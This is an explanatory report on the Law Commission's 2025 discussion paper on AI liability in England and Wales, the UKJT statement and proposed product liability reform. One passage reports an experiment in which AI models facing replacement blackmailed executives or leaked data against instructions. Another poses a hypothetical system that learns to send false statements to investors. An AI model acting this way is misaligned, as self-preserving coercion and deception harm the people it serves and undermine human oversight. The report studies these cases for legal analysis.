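# The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper "AI and the Law" (England and Wales)

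## What the Law Commission published, and the law it starts from

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) is a short discussion paper on the legal problems that artificial intelligence raises in England and Wales. It is mainly about liability. As AI systems operate with less human control, they may cause harm for which no person or company is legally liable. The Commission calls this a liability gap. The paper does not propose ways to close these gaps, but it ends by discussing whether some AI systems should one day become legal persons.

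### The Commission and its usual work

The Law Commissions Act 1965 created the Law Commission, a small, independent public body. A senior judge chairs it, and its lawyers keep the law of England and Wales under review. The Commission's *Making the law fair, modern, simple and cost-effective* (2025) outlines its ordinary method. The Commission agrees a project with ministers, publishes a consultation paper on the issues and possible solutions, and collects views from lawyers, academics, interest groups and the public. It then sends the Government detailed recommendations, with draft legislation where useful.

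Those recommendations change nothing by themselves, because only Parliament can change the law. The Law Commission has made more than 350 sets of recommendations since 1965, and about two-thirds have taken effect. Under a protocol that the Law Commission describes in *Implementation of our reports*, the responsible minister gives a final response within a year, but that response may be to reject the recommendations or delay them. For example, the Commission finished a report and draft legislation on surrogacy in March 2023. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026), ministers do not intend to bring the legislation forward for now because time for new bills is short.

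### A paper without proposals

*AI and the Law* comes before any of these stages. The Commission published it on 31 July 2025. The news service MLex noted the same day, in *UK Law Commission highlights AI's impact on law, potential remedies* (2025), that it lacked the reform proposals the Commission's papers typically contain. The paper is 23 pages long, and the Commission describes it as "intentionally high-level". Its aim is to make a wide audience aware of the issues and to help identify the areas of law most in need of reform. Sir Peter Fraser, who chairs the Commission, called it "a step towards future law reform, where it is required" in the Law Commission's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. The Commission had not concluded that any particular law needed to change.

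The central team was Laura Burgoyne (manager), Michael Workman (lead lawyer, on secondment from the law firm Steptoe) and Saiba Ahuja (research assistant). Workman also belonged to the expert group for the later Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms (the UKJT statement), which presents a more confident view of existing law than the discussion paper. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published the statement in July 2026. It does not bind the courts. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, lists the statement's drafters and advisers.

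The Commission gives a practical reason for addressing the subject early. If it is unclear who would be liable for an AI system, insurers may refuse to cover it, and projects that need insurance may never start. If a project goes ahead uninsured and someone is hurt, the victim may go without help or depend on public money.

The Commission had dealt with AI in two earlier projects. One, on intimate image abuse, covered deepfakes, the realistic fake images that AI can generate. Parliament closely followed the project's report in the Online Safety Act 2023, which created four new offences of sharing or threatening to share intimate images. In such a case, the offender is the human who shares the image, and AI is only the tool.

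Automated vehicles were harder because the machine does the driving. Ministers asked for a review in March 2018, and in January 2022 the Commission and its Scottish counterpart recommended that the person in the driving seat should not be responsible for how a car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is in use. The company that obtained the authorisation would face regulatory sanctions instead, according to the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed, and the Ministry of Justice says the Government intends to finish implementing it in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, reform for one kind of machine will have taken more than nine years, which makes it easier to see why the Commission wanted to start a discussion before it had a reform to offer. In July 2025 it was also working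 on a project on autonomous aircraft and had another planned on product liability.

### What the Commission means by AI

People who work on AI have never agreed on a definition. The Commission uses one from an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input what output to produce. The output may be a prediction, recommendation, decision or piece of content, and it may affect a physical or virtual environment. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

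In the Commission's view, those two properties distinguish modern AI from most of what was called AI in the twentieth century. Programmers wrote the older systems' rules themselves, so the same input gave the same output and the results were fairly predictable. Developers of modern systems instead use machine learning, in which they train a model on large amounts of data and the patterns that govern its outputs emerge from the training.

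Autonomy is a system's ability to pursue objectives with little or no human input, control or oversight. AlphaGo, a program that beat professional players at the board game Go, chose its moves without human direction. The Commission's everyday example is an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks. A user tells it to arrange a holiday within a budget, and it picks a destination, compares hotels and pays for the flights. It might also negotiate the room price with the hotel's agent while no human watches on either side.

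Adaptiveness is the ability to learn and so to change outputs over time. The Commission again uses AlphaGo as its example, because it played strategies that nobody had taught it, including a move that expert observers thought was a mistake until it proved sound. But AlphaGo had learned its strategies in training, before the match, whereas the OECD definition concerns change after deployment. A court might want to distinguish the two, because a developer can test a system that has finished learning, but nobody can test in advance how a system will change while a customer is using it. Most large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, learn mainly before release, so their developers have more opportunity to find faults than the word "adaptive" suggests.

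Testing has limits. The Commission cites a 2025 experiment in which the AI developer Anthropic gave 16 models access to email in a fictional company. When the models learned that the company would replace them, or that its aims now conflicted with theirs, some blackmailed executives or leaked sensitive information, even after being expressly told not to. Because the setting was artificial, the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that instructions don't reliably control a model's behaviour.

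The third property is opacity, the difficulty of explaining why a system produced a particular output. One cause is secrecy, since companies spend heavily on their models and guard the details. In the Wisconsin case of *State v Loomis* (2016), a court had sentenced a man partly on the basis of a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose method was a trade secret. He argued that this violated his right to due process. The state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge, partly because the score drew on public data and the man's own answers, and partly because it was not the only factor in the sentence.

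Opacity also has a cause that disclosure would not remove. A modern model is an enormous mathematical function, and its designers can inspect every number in it without being able to say why it gave one answer rather than another. Asking the model is of limited use, since its explanation is another output of the same process. The two causes call for different treatment in court, because a judge can order a company to disclose a secret but not an explanation that nobody has.

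The Commission cites some commentators who see a double standard here, because nobody can explain a human decision by looking at neurons either. That is true, but a court can question a person about their reasons and compare the answers with other evidence. The Commission doubts that doing the same with a machine is worth much.

The first of the paper's three themes is autonomy and adaptiveness, and opacity is relevant to all three. The second theme is how people rely on AI and oversee it. Lawyers in several countries have cited cases that an AI system made up, and the Commission finds that problem straightforward because a lawyer can check whether a case exists. A doctor has a harder choice when a diagnostic system that outperforms human specialists recommends chemotherapy and the doctor disagrees. The doctor could breach their duty by either overruling the system or deferring to it.

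The third theme, training and data, covers the use of copyright works to train models and the difficulty of getting informed consent to use personal data when nobody can explain how it is used. The Commission also warns that a model can reproduce bias in its training data, leading people who rely on its outputs to discriminate unlawfully without knowing it.

### How the technical account has aged

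Parts of this description were out of date by late 2026. The Commission wrote that AI models cannot check their answers on the basis of an understanding of the world, and it mentioned only in an endnote the technique of having a model work through a problem in steps. Current models routinely run the code they have written, look things up and correct mistakes before they answer. It is still debatable whether that amounts to understanding, but the Commission's statement is no longer an accurate practical guide to what the systems can do.

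The holiday-booking agent is also a modest example by current standards. Agents now write and test software for long periods with little supervision, and their use has spread well beyond software companies. *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes firms moving from AI that assists with decisions towards systems that make decisions and act under human oversight.

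The remarks on opacity have held up better. Tom Whittaker, a member of the UKJT's expert group, reports in his summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the UKJT statement still treats opaque reasoning as part of what distinguishes AI, and counts causation in opaque systems among the hardest problems. The Commission's legal argument still holds although its examples have dated, because it depends on how little control people have over a system, not on how badly the system reasons.

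### The law of liability in outline

A person or thing with legal personality can hold rights and duties, own property, and sue or be sued in its own name. Human beings have legal personality, and the law also gives it to companies, although a company's rights and duties differ from a human being's. A dog has no legal personality, so someone it bites must claim against its keeper. An AI system has no legal personality either, so it cannot be sued for harm it causes.

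When one person harms another and no contract between them covers the matter, the usual claim is in negligence. A claimant has to prove several things on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not. Suppose a garage leaves a wheel loose and the car later crashes:

- **Duty.** The garage must have owed the injured person a duty of care. It owes one to its customer and to others on the road.
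- **Breach.** It must have fallen below the standard of a reasonably careful garage. If the wheel failed because of a flaw in the metal that no reasonable inspection would have found, there is no breach and the claim fails.
- **"But for" causation.** The crash would not have happened but for the breach. A garage can also argue that an intervening cause broke the chain, for instance that a vandal loosened the wheel again overnight.
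- **Reasonable foreseeability.** The harm must be of a kind that a reasonable person in the garage's position could have foreseen. Even a very small risk can qualify, and the claimant need not show that the exact sequence of events was foreseeable.

The prosecution must prove a criminal case beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in civil cases. For most offences, it must also prove a mental element, which is a particular state of mind. For perjury, the defendant must have known that the statement was false or not believed it to be true. For some offences, recklessness is enough, which usually means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. A few civil claims also have a mental element, such as a claim against someone who received trust property knowing that it came from a breach of trust.

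A company has no mind, so the law attributes a person's state of mind to it. Under the traditional test, a company is guilty only if the guilty person was its "directing mind and will", which in practice means someone very senior. A 2023 Act widened this for certain economic crimes to include senior managers acting within their authority. Under both tests, the prosecution must first show that a human being had the guilty state of mind.

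Two further kinds of liability do not require proof that the defendant was at fault. Strict liability requires no proof of fault by anyone. The main example here is the Consumer Protection Act 1987 (the 1987 Act), which makes producers strictly liable for defective products but probably does not cover software on its own. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong that another committed, typically an employer for an employee's wrong. Whittaker explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because the system is not a legal person. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully.

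### Why a person must be found

The Law Commission's central inference from these rules is that anyone who wants compensation or a conviction has to find a human being or a company to hold accountable for what an AI system does, because nobody can sue or prosecute the system itself. There are usually many candidates. The AI supply chain, meaning the separate parties that supply data, train, adapt, package, sell and use a system, may include half a dozen firms in as many countries. But outside strict liability, each of them answers for its own conduct and state of mind, or for those of its human staff.

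If an employee does a job carelessly and someone is hurt, the employee has committed a wrong and the company is vicariously liable for it. If the company gives the same job to an AI system and the same harm results, there is no employee whose wrong the company can be liable for. The victim must show that the company, or another firm further up the supply chain, was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the system, and all of them may have taken reasonable care. The same problem can arise in criminal law, where an AI system's false statement may reach investors without any person having known about it or consciously taken that risk.

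The Commission presents this as a possibility and does not claim to have found an actual case. It expects gaps mainly with highly autonomous and adaptive systems, since other systems are easier to predict and control. It does not assume that every gap needs filling. The driver whose wheel had a hidden flaw also has no claim in negligence against the garage, and few people would call that a defect in the law.

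## Whether existing law leaves no one liable

The Law Commission uses hypothetical cases to explore its concern about liability gaps. In the three main ones, a household robot injures a baby, a medical diagnosis system built by several firms harms a patient, and an AI system sends false statements to investors. Very few claims about AI harm have reached the English courts, so nobody can yet compare these examples with decided cases. The UKJT statement is the fullest argument that existing law is adequate. It covers the claims the baby's family and the patient might bring, but not criminal law.

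### The household robot

A company sells a robot that cleans and does small repairs around the home without supervision. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and they followed every applicable standard. It harmed nobody in a very large number of tests. Then one of the robots injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. It may have misidentified the child as rubbish, or it may have calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess.

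The makers could argue that they could not have foreseen the injury. The Law Commission sees a difficulty with that defence, because a machine that moves around the same rooms as a baby might hurt the baby. That risk is probably enough for the injury to count as foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted how it would happen.

The claim may still fail for lack of a breach. If the makers took all reasonable precautions, they met the standard of care and are not liable in negligence, however foreseeable the injury was. More thorough testing therefore weakens the family's claim.

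The Commission also asks whether every harm from an unpredictable system is foreseeable, since "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". If so, foreseeability would rule out few claims, and most cases would depend on how much care a court thought reasonable. Courts would find this hard to judge for a new kind of machine, because there is little established practice to compare with.

The family could also struggle to prove causation. Suppose their lawyers discover that the makers never tested the robot around crawling infants. That may have been careless, but the family would also have to show that such tests would have revealed the fault, and nobody knows what the fault was. The makers might also argue that the robot's unpredicted action was an intervening cause.

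The robot example is weaker evidence of a gap than it appears, because the Commission uses it only to examine negligence. A robot is a physical product, so its producer could also be strictly liable under the 1987 Act if the robot was defective. A family harmed by software alone probably could not rely on the Act.

### What the UKJT says about negligence

The UKJT published its final statement on 7 July 2026, after consulting on a draft in January and February. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Six barristers, led by Matthew Lavy KC, wrote the statement. It is not binding, but courts may well follow it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges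 have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

The statement covers only unintended harm under private law. Whittaker lists further exclusions, including data protection, intellectual property and public authorities' use of AI. Lavy told the Law Gazette that the drafters "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be". But in remarks published by Legal IT Insider, Lavy also said that remedies for AI harms do not require a new liability regime, which comes close to such an opinion. The statement is best read as a prediction of what judges would do, made by expert lawyers who are confident in the common law.

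The UKJT defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the drafters trace most of AI's special difficulties to this autonomy: the link between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque and the user has limited control. The definition does not separately require adaptiveness, which the OECD definition mentions.

The UKJT expects firms in an AI supply chain to allocate liability among themselves mostly by contract. Someone who has no contract with them, like the infant, has to rely mainly on negligence, and the drafters see "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI failures. According to the Law Gazette, Lavy makes the practical argument that somebody always decided to use the system. A court can examine whether that decision was careless without deciding whether the system itself was.

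It is less certain how far this helps when a system is highly autonomous. According to Pinsent Masons, the UKJT's view is that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in autonomous mode. But A&O Shearman report that the UKJT also accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) develops further.

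Vicarious liability would not help the family either, because it depends on another person's wrong, as the barrister Mandagere notes in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026). So the drafters and the Commission largely agree about the robot. Lavy acknowledged at the launch that consultation respondents had asked about harm that follows a non-negligent decision to use AI, and that the 1987 Act does not extend to pure software. On the statement's analysis, those victims have no claim in negligence. Its optimistic conclusion depends on such cases being uncommon, and there is not yet enough litigation to show whether they are.

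### The diagnosis system

In the second example, a healthcare provider hires a company to build a diagnosis system. The company starts with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another firm developed, and trains it further for the medical task. A specialist firm helps the provider collect and prepare the training data, and a software developer writes the program around the model. The provider's staff then use the system to treat patients.

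The provider probably owes its patients a duty of care. But the Law Commission thinks it might be hard to prove the provider negligent if it used the system as intended and acted reasonably. The mistake may have happened further up the supply chain, where it is less clear who owes the patient a duty.

Courts consider how close a defendant was to the victim and how far it could have prevented the harm. Here those factors point to different firms. The provider deals with the patient and can stop using the system, but it may have had little control over its design. The data firm never meets the patient, but its work may have strongly influenced the diagnosis.

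The Commission accepts that long supply chains are an old problem. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which concerned a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the courts established that a manufacturer could owe a duty to a consumer who had not bought from it directly. The principle could extend to AI, but tracing a misdiagnosis to one firm's choice of data is harder than identifying what the maker of a bottled drink did wrong.

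The UKJT's strongest answer is that some duties are non-delegable, which means that whoever owes them stays responsible even after giving the work to somebody else. The patient therefore does not have to identify the careless firm. Examples include a hospital's duty to keep its patients safe and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. A&O Shearman report the UKJT's view that an NHS trust could be liable for harm from a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. The trust could then claim a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

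Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the drafters added this analysis after the consultation. The analysis closes much of the gap in the Commission's example, but not all of it. The patient must still show that the tool was at fault, and a missed tumour may not prove that, since good radiologists also miss some. The trust can recover a contribution only from someone who is also liable to the patient, so if the developer was careful, the trust may have to bear the whole loss. The family with the robot could not use this argument against the robot's makers unless a court recognised a similar duty between them, which would be a considerable step.

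### When a developer owes a duty

The UKJT distinguishes between narrow applications and general-purpose models when it considers claims against the firms themselves. According to A&O Shearman, the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The developer of the underlying foundation model is much less likely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Such a model has so many possible uses that it may be hard to show that its developer should have foreseen a particular one.

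The hospital may want the application developer to accept liability for errors, while the foundation model developer may refuse to share the cost. In practice, a patient's compensation may depend on whether the company most likely to owe a duty can afford to pay.

The UKJT also suggests that a developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has already issued updates to deal with risks. This could discourage developers from fixing their products. A&O Shearman expects developers to have a stronger incentive to fix known faults, because leaving them alone makes both harm and a successful claim more likely. The firm points to *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that software developers owed duties to cryptocurrency owners partly because they actively updated the code.

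A developer might be liable even when someone else misuses its system, if it created a "source of danger" by releasing the system without suitable safeguards, knowing it could cause harm. The UKJT expects such cases to be rare and compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will use the knives to commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal allowed a similar claim to proceed. The court thought it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty after selling a ship that was likely to end up in a dangerous Bangladeshi breaking yard, but it did not decide whether the broker was liable.

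Professionals who use AI have clearer duties. A radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether or not they use an AI tool, and may breach it by using an unsuitable system or failing to check its output. The UKJT adds that a professional may also be negligent for failing to use AI if a competent colleague would have used it. Its example is a radiologist who misses a cancer that an available and highly effective system could have detected.

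The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members represent injured people, found that example too simple. APIL's *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to the draft, argued that failing to use cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent. A tool becomes part of the required standard only after large studies have shown its benefit and both clinical guidelines and medical colleges have recommended it. Both positions apply the same test, under which a doctor must do what a responsible body of doctors would do. In APIL's view, the profession may take years to change its practice, and a patient harmed before then would probably have no claim on this basis.

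### Proving what went wrong

Even if one of these firms owes the patient a duty, the patient may have to explain why the system produced the wrong diagnosis. The Law Commission warns that this will probably require expensive expert evidence, and even the experts may be unable to explain the error because the system is opaque.

The UKJT thinks that the "but for" test will often still work. Experts could rerun a system with different inputs or safeguards and see whether the result changes, without having to understand every step of its reasoning. If the defendant failed to keep records that would have settled the matter, a court could draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously.

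Courts can also relax the causation test, for example by asking whether a breach made a "material contribution to damage". This approach applies when several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. If poor data from one firm and inadequate testing by another together produced a faulty diagnosis, the patient could succeed by showing that a firm's breach contributed materially to the harm. Mishcon de Reya report that courts already use this approach in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and that the UKJT sees no reason in principle not to apply it to AI.

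The other route comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). Workers had developed the cancer mesothelioma after more than one employer exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not establish which exposure had caused it. The House of Lords held that an employer could be liable if its breach had materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury, so it might help a patient but is less promising for someone who lost money.

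Lavy cites the mesothelioma cases as a reason to think the causation gap is "more theoretical than real", in the Law Gazette's paraphrase. Both routes help a claimant who can prove that a firm was careless but not that its carelessness caused the harm. But they require a breach of duty, so they don't help the family whose robot came from a careful manufacturer.

APIL also worried that cases might not get that far. The draft statement left open whether courts would treat causation differently for AI, and APIL said this uncertainty would make claims very risky for law firms to take on, so injured people might not find a lawyer. Someone hurt by a household appliance might have the appliance but no access to the software that ran it, especially before proceedings began. APIL also feared that a court might treat a system's learning as an intervening cause, leaving no one liable. Its members have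 a professional interest in easier claims, but the objection is serious, because flexible legal principles are of little use to people who cannot afford to go to court.

The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors, made a similar point in March 2026. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, told the Law Gazette that it needs to be easier to prove in law what caused AI harm and who should pay. When the final statement appeared in July, the Law Society's vice president, Brett Dixon, welcomed the clarity it gave solicitors about using AI. But he said uncertainty remained over product liability for AI software and over harm without evidence of negligence, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain*. Lavy discussed much the same gaps at the launch.

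### False statements to investors

The third example concerns a crime. A company uses an AI system for all its communication with investors and potential investors. The system learns that people are more likely to sign agreements if it makes false statements about the company's investment products. It writes and sends the messages by itself, and no employee reads them first.

The offence in section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 requires, among other things, that a person knowingly or recklessly make a false statement. The person must also intend the statement to induce someone to enter into a relevant agreement, or be reckless about whether it may do so. To convict the company, the prosecution would have to show that the company made the statements and had the necessary state of mind. The Law Commission assumes that the company made them.

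Knowledge would be difficult to prove because nobody at the company had seen the false statements. On recklessness, the Commission points out that the company knew messages were going out, but not about any particular one. Using the system may also have been reasonable if the developers had tested it well and false statements seemed very unlikely.

The Commission may overstate how hard it would be to show awareness of a risk. Elsewhere in the paper, it describes AI systems' tendency to make things up as well known, so a manager who lets one write to investors without checking what it says will find it hard to deny knowing of any risk. The manager could reply that an occasional mistake is a different risk from a system learning to mislead people because it increases sales. A court would have to decide how specific the awareness must be. But after the first credible complaint, a manager who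 left the system running would have a much weaker excuse.

The prosecution must also attribute a human being's guilty state of mind to the company. If the head of investor relations learned that the system exaggerated returns and kept using it, the company could be guilty under the senior-manager rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, where that rule applies, even if that person were too junior to count as its "directing mind and will". But the rule requires a senior manager to have committed the offence. In the Commission's example no manager did, so there is no guilty state of mind to attribute to the company. The Crime and Policing Bill, which was before Parliament when the Commission wrote, contained provisions extending the rule to all offences, but it would still require a guilty manager.

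The 2023 Act also created an offence of failing to prevent fraud, under which a company can be guilty when an employee or other relevant person commits fraud. This offence would be relevant if an employee had deliberately set up the system to deceive investors. But it too depends on a person having committed the underlying fraud, and an AI system is not a person. Neither rule therefore covers a false statement for which no human had the guilty state of mind.

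The investors may still be able to recover their money. A claim in deceit faces a similar problem to the prosecution, because a person must have known or believed that the statement was false, or been reckless about whether it was. The UKJT thinks this requirement can be met without anyone having reviewed each message, if people were sufficiently involved in setting the system's objectives or deploying it. Negligent misstatement, a civil claim for carelessly giving false information, does not require dishonesty. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT expects courts to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. The investors would still have to prove carelessness, but the gap in existing law in this example is mainly in criminal punishment.

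Mark Dsouza, a criminal law academic, argues in the chapter "Don't Panic: Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law 101" (2021) that existing criminal law can deal with AI, at least in the medium term. The Commission cites this view in an endnote, and cites the same chapter when it says that the reasonableness of a risk depends on how a company deployed its system. This suggests that prosecutors could reach many cases under existing law by examining the human decision to use the system, even when no human chose its words. The approach works less well as people supervise systems less closely, and Dsouza wrote before today's AI agents existed. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, asks more generally whether criminal law's traditional ideas of personhood, causation and guilty mind are adequate for AI, though not specifically in English law.

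The Law Commission cautions that not every gap in liability is a defect. Whether a gap is acceptable depends on the purposes of civil and criminal liability, which may lead to different answers. An injured baby needs care whether or not anyone was careless, and a manufacturer can usually insure against the cost more easily than a family can. Criminal law is more concerned with blame, so if nobody at the investment company knew about the false statements or took an unreasonable risk, an acquittal may be the right result.

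## Proposals to extend liability by statute

In the Consumer Protection Act 1987, Parliament made manufacturers liable for injuries caused by their physical products, even if they were careful. The Law Commission has provisionally proposed extending the Act to AI systems. This would help people who are physically injured by software, but would do little for someone whose visa application an opaque system has rejected. The Commission has a separate project on decisions of that kind.

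### How the 1987 Act works

A claimant under Part 1 of the Act must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage of a kind the Act covers. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. To decide that, a court considers how the producer marketed the product, what warnings came with it, what people might reasonably do with it and when the producer supplied it.

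Strict liability therefore still involves a judgement about how safe a product ought to be, and judges have approached this differently. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The High Court refused to consider whether the blood service could have avoided the infections, and the patients won. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), which concerned artificial hips, the court was willing to consider whether a risk was avoidable and to weigh that risk against the product's benefits. The claimants lost both cases. The choice of approach could decide some claims about AI, because some systems make mistakes that no developer knows how to eliminate.

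The main defendant is the producer, usually the manufacturer. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's product can also be liable, as can whoever imported the product into the UK. A shop is liable only if it fails to tell the claimant who supplied or produced the product. None of them can use a contract term to exclude liability to the injured person.

The Act covers death, personal injury and damage worth more than £275 to property meant for private use. It does not cover purely financial loss.

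Lawyers use the phrase "state of the art" for two different rules. In the terms of reference for its *Product Liability* review, the Law Commission uses it for the rule that a product is not defective merely because a later one is safer. The phrase also refers to a defence, which requires the producer to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of supply would not have revealed the defect. The court in the hepatitis case interpreted this defence narrowly, holding that producers who know about a risk cannot rely on it, even if they cannot tell which items are affected. Developers of language models know that their systems sometimes make things up, but cannot predict which answers will be false. On the court's reasoning, the defence would rarely excuse an ordinary false answer, but it might excuse a kind of failure that nobody had seen before.

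A claimant normally has three years to sue, starting from the damage or from when they could have discovered the relevant facts. A "long-stop" also ends the right to claim ten years after the product was supplied. It is hard to say when those ten years begin for an online system that its developer changes every few weeks.

### Why online software probably falls outside the Act

The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and lawyers generally understand goods to be physical things. Software built into a car or a robot is part of a physical product, so a fault in the software can make the whole product defective. Software that a customer downloads or uses through a website is not part of a physical product, so it may fall outside the definition. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a Court of Appeal judge said in passing that a disk was goods but the program on it was not.

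Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* notes that the Law Commission shared this doubt about software in *AI and the Law*. The distinction is hard to defend on policy grounds, because two people could suffer the same injury from the same faulty code, and only the one who bought it inside a machine would have a strict liability claim.

### A review that predates the discussion paper

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the product liability review followed a 2021 consultation on the Commission's Fourteenth Programme of law reform, its list of future projects. Separate consultations by the Office for Product Safety and Standards had also shown support for changing the Act. The discussion paper did not prompt the review. RPC's *Product Regulation* dates the start of the review to 31 July 2025, the day the discussion paper appeared, while Pinsent Masons' *Clues emerge as to how UK product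 liability law might be reformed* dates it to September.

The Commission's project on autonomous aircraft also predates the discussion paper. In 2024 the Commission consulted on how aviation rules written for human pilots should apply to drones and other aircraft that fly with little or no human control.

The discussion paper's ideas seem to have influenced the content of the product liability review. In the terms of reference, published on 8 December 2025, the Commission wrote that the Act was "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of technologies such as AI. It suggested that a defect might be too difficult to prove because of opacity, autonomy and adaptiveness, the three properties on which the discussion paper had based its account of AI. Under the terms of reference, the review must also consider how to promote innovation and the adoption of new technology.

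The Commission published its consultation paper on 8 October 2026. Responses are due by 14 January 2027, and the final report should follow in late 2027, according to the Law Commission's project page, *Product liability*. The Government would then have to respond and Parliament would have to pass a bill, so an Act before 2029 would be quick.

### The proposals applied to an AI health adviser

Suppose a company in Leeds adapts an American developer's foundation model to run an AI health adviser that people use only through a website. A man who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks whether he can use ibuprofen for back pain, and the adviser tells him he can. Ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to toxic levels. He takes both drugs for two weeks and suffers lasting kidney damage.

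His claim under the present Act probably fails immediately, because nobody supplied him with a physical product. Even if the adviser had come on a disk, the company could argue that the advice, not the disk, hurt him. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in *VI v KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. English courts do not have to follow that decision but may take it into account.

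The man could also sue in negligence, with the difficulties that involves. If he paid for the adviser, he might have a contract claim under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality whether or not the seller was careless. But a court might decide that he had bought a service, in which case the company need only have used reasonable care. If the adviser was free, he may have no contract claim.

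The Law Commission's proposals would remove the first obstacle by defining "product" to include software and AI systems, whether built into a machine or supplied online, and "supply" to include digital delivery. This would also weaken the argument from the horseradish case, because the purpose of an AI health adviser is to give advice.

He would then need a defendant, most obviously the Leeds company that produced the adviser. If that company were based abroad, he might be able to sue a business in the UK instead, because the Commission proposes to extend liability to online marketplaces, fulfilment service providers (businesses that store and send out goods for sellers) and producers' authorised representatives in the UK. An app store might count as a marketplace, depending on how Parliament worded the definition.

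The American developer might also be liable. The present Act already applies to the makers of defective components, and a foundation model is much like a component. But the man would have to show that the model was defective when the developer supplied it, and the developer would probably reply that the Leeds company introduced the fault when it adapted the model for medical use. The Commission proposes to clarify who is liable after a substantial modification, which matters because AI firms routinely build on one another's models.

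The main dispute would be over whether the system was defective. The man could argue that any competent pharmacist would have warned him, and that people are entitled to expect the same from a product sold as a health adviser. The company could point to a notice telling users to consult a doctor, and to evidence that its system makes fewer mistakes than people do. A court would have to decide whether to judge the system by this one answer or by its whole record. The artificial hip cases give the company some support, because they allow a court to weigh a product's benefits against its risks. The Commission wants a clearer and more structured test of defect, which could still favour either side.

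He would have more difficulty if he had not saved the conversation and the company had since replaced the model. For "cases involving exceptional evidential difficulties", the Commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court treats the product as defective unless the producer proves that it was not. A risk-sharing mechanism would presumably divide the loss between the two sides.

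The presumption's effect would depend heavily on how courts interpreted "exceptional". Nearly every claimant could say that an AI system is too opaque to explain. If that were enough, producers would routinely have to prove that their systems were safe. If courts required more, the presumption might not help many of the people it was meant for. It would probably be most useful in cases like the household robot, where nobody can find out what went wrong.

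Even with a presumption of defect, the man would have to prove causation. He would need to show that he took the ibuprofen because of the adviser's answer and that the drug damaged his kidneys. Long-term use of lithium can also harm the kidneys, so the company would have a plausible alternative explanation. Medical experts would have to settle which drug caused the damage, a question unrelated to AI.

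The proposals would also change which kinds of harm the Act covers. They include a new framework for psychiatric harm, which could matter if a chatbot made a user's mental illness worse. People could claim for the destruction or corruption of data, and for damage to property they use for both work and private life, such as a laptop. The Commission's list of key proposals does not include purely financial loss, so investors misled by an AI system would still have to rely on other claims.

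The existing defences would remain, adapted for digital products. The long-stop period would restart when a producer substantially modified a product, and it would last 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear. Restarting the period deals reasonably well with updates that a developer chooses to release. It is less clear what should happen when a system changes by learning from its users, because the developer may not have decided on any particular change.

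The proposals would narrow the liability gap, but some injured people would still have no claim. If the court found that the adviser was as safe as people were entitled to expect, the man would bear the loss himself.

### Support and likely objections

A review had broad support before the Commission made any proposals. The terms of reference mention concerns from specialist lawyers, industry and consumer groups, and insurers. The Law Society had named product liability for AI software among the problems that remained after the UKJT statement.

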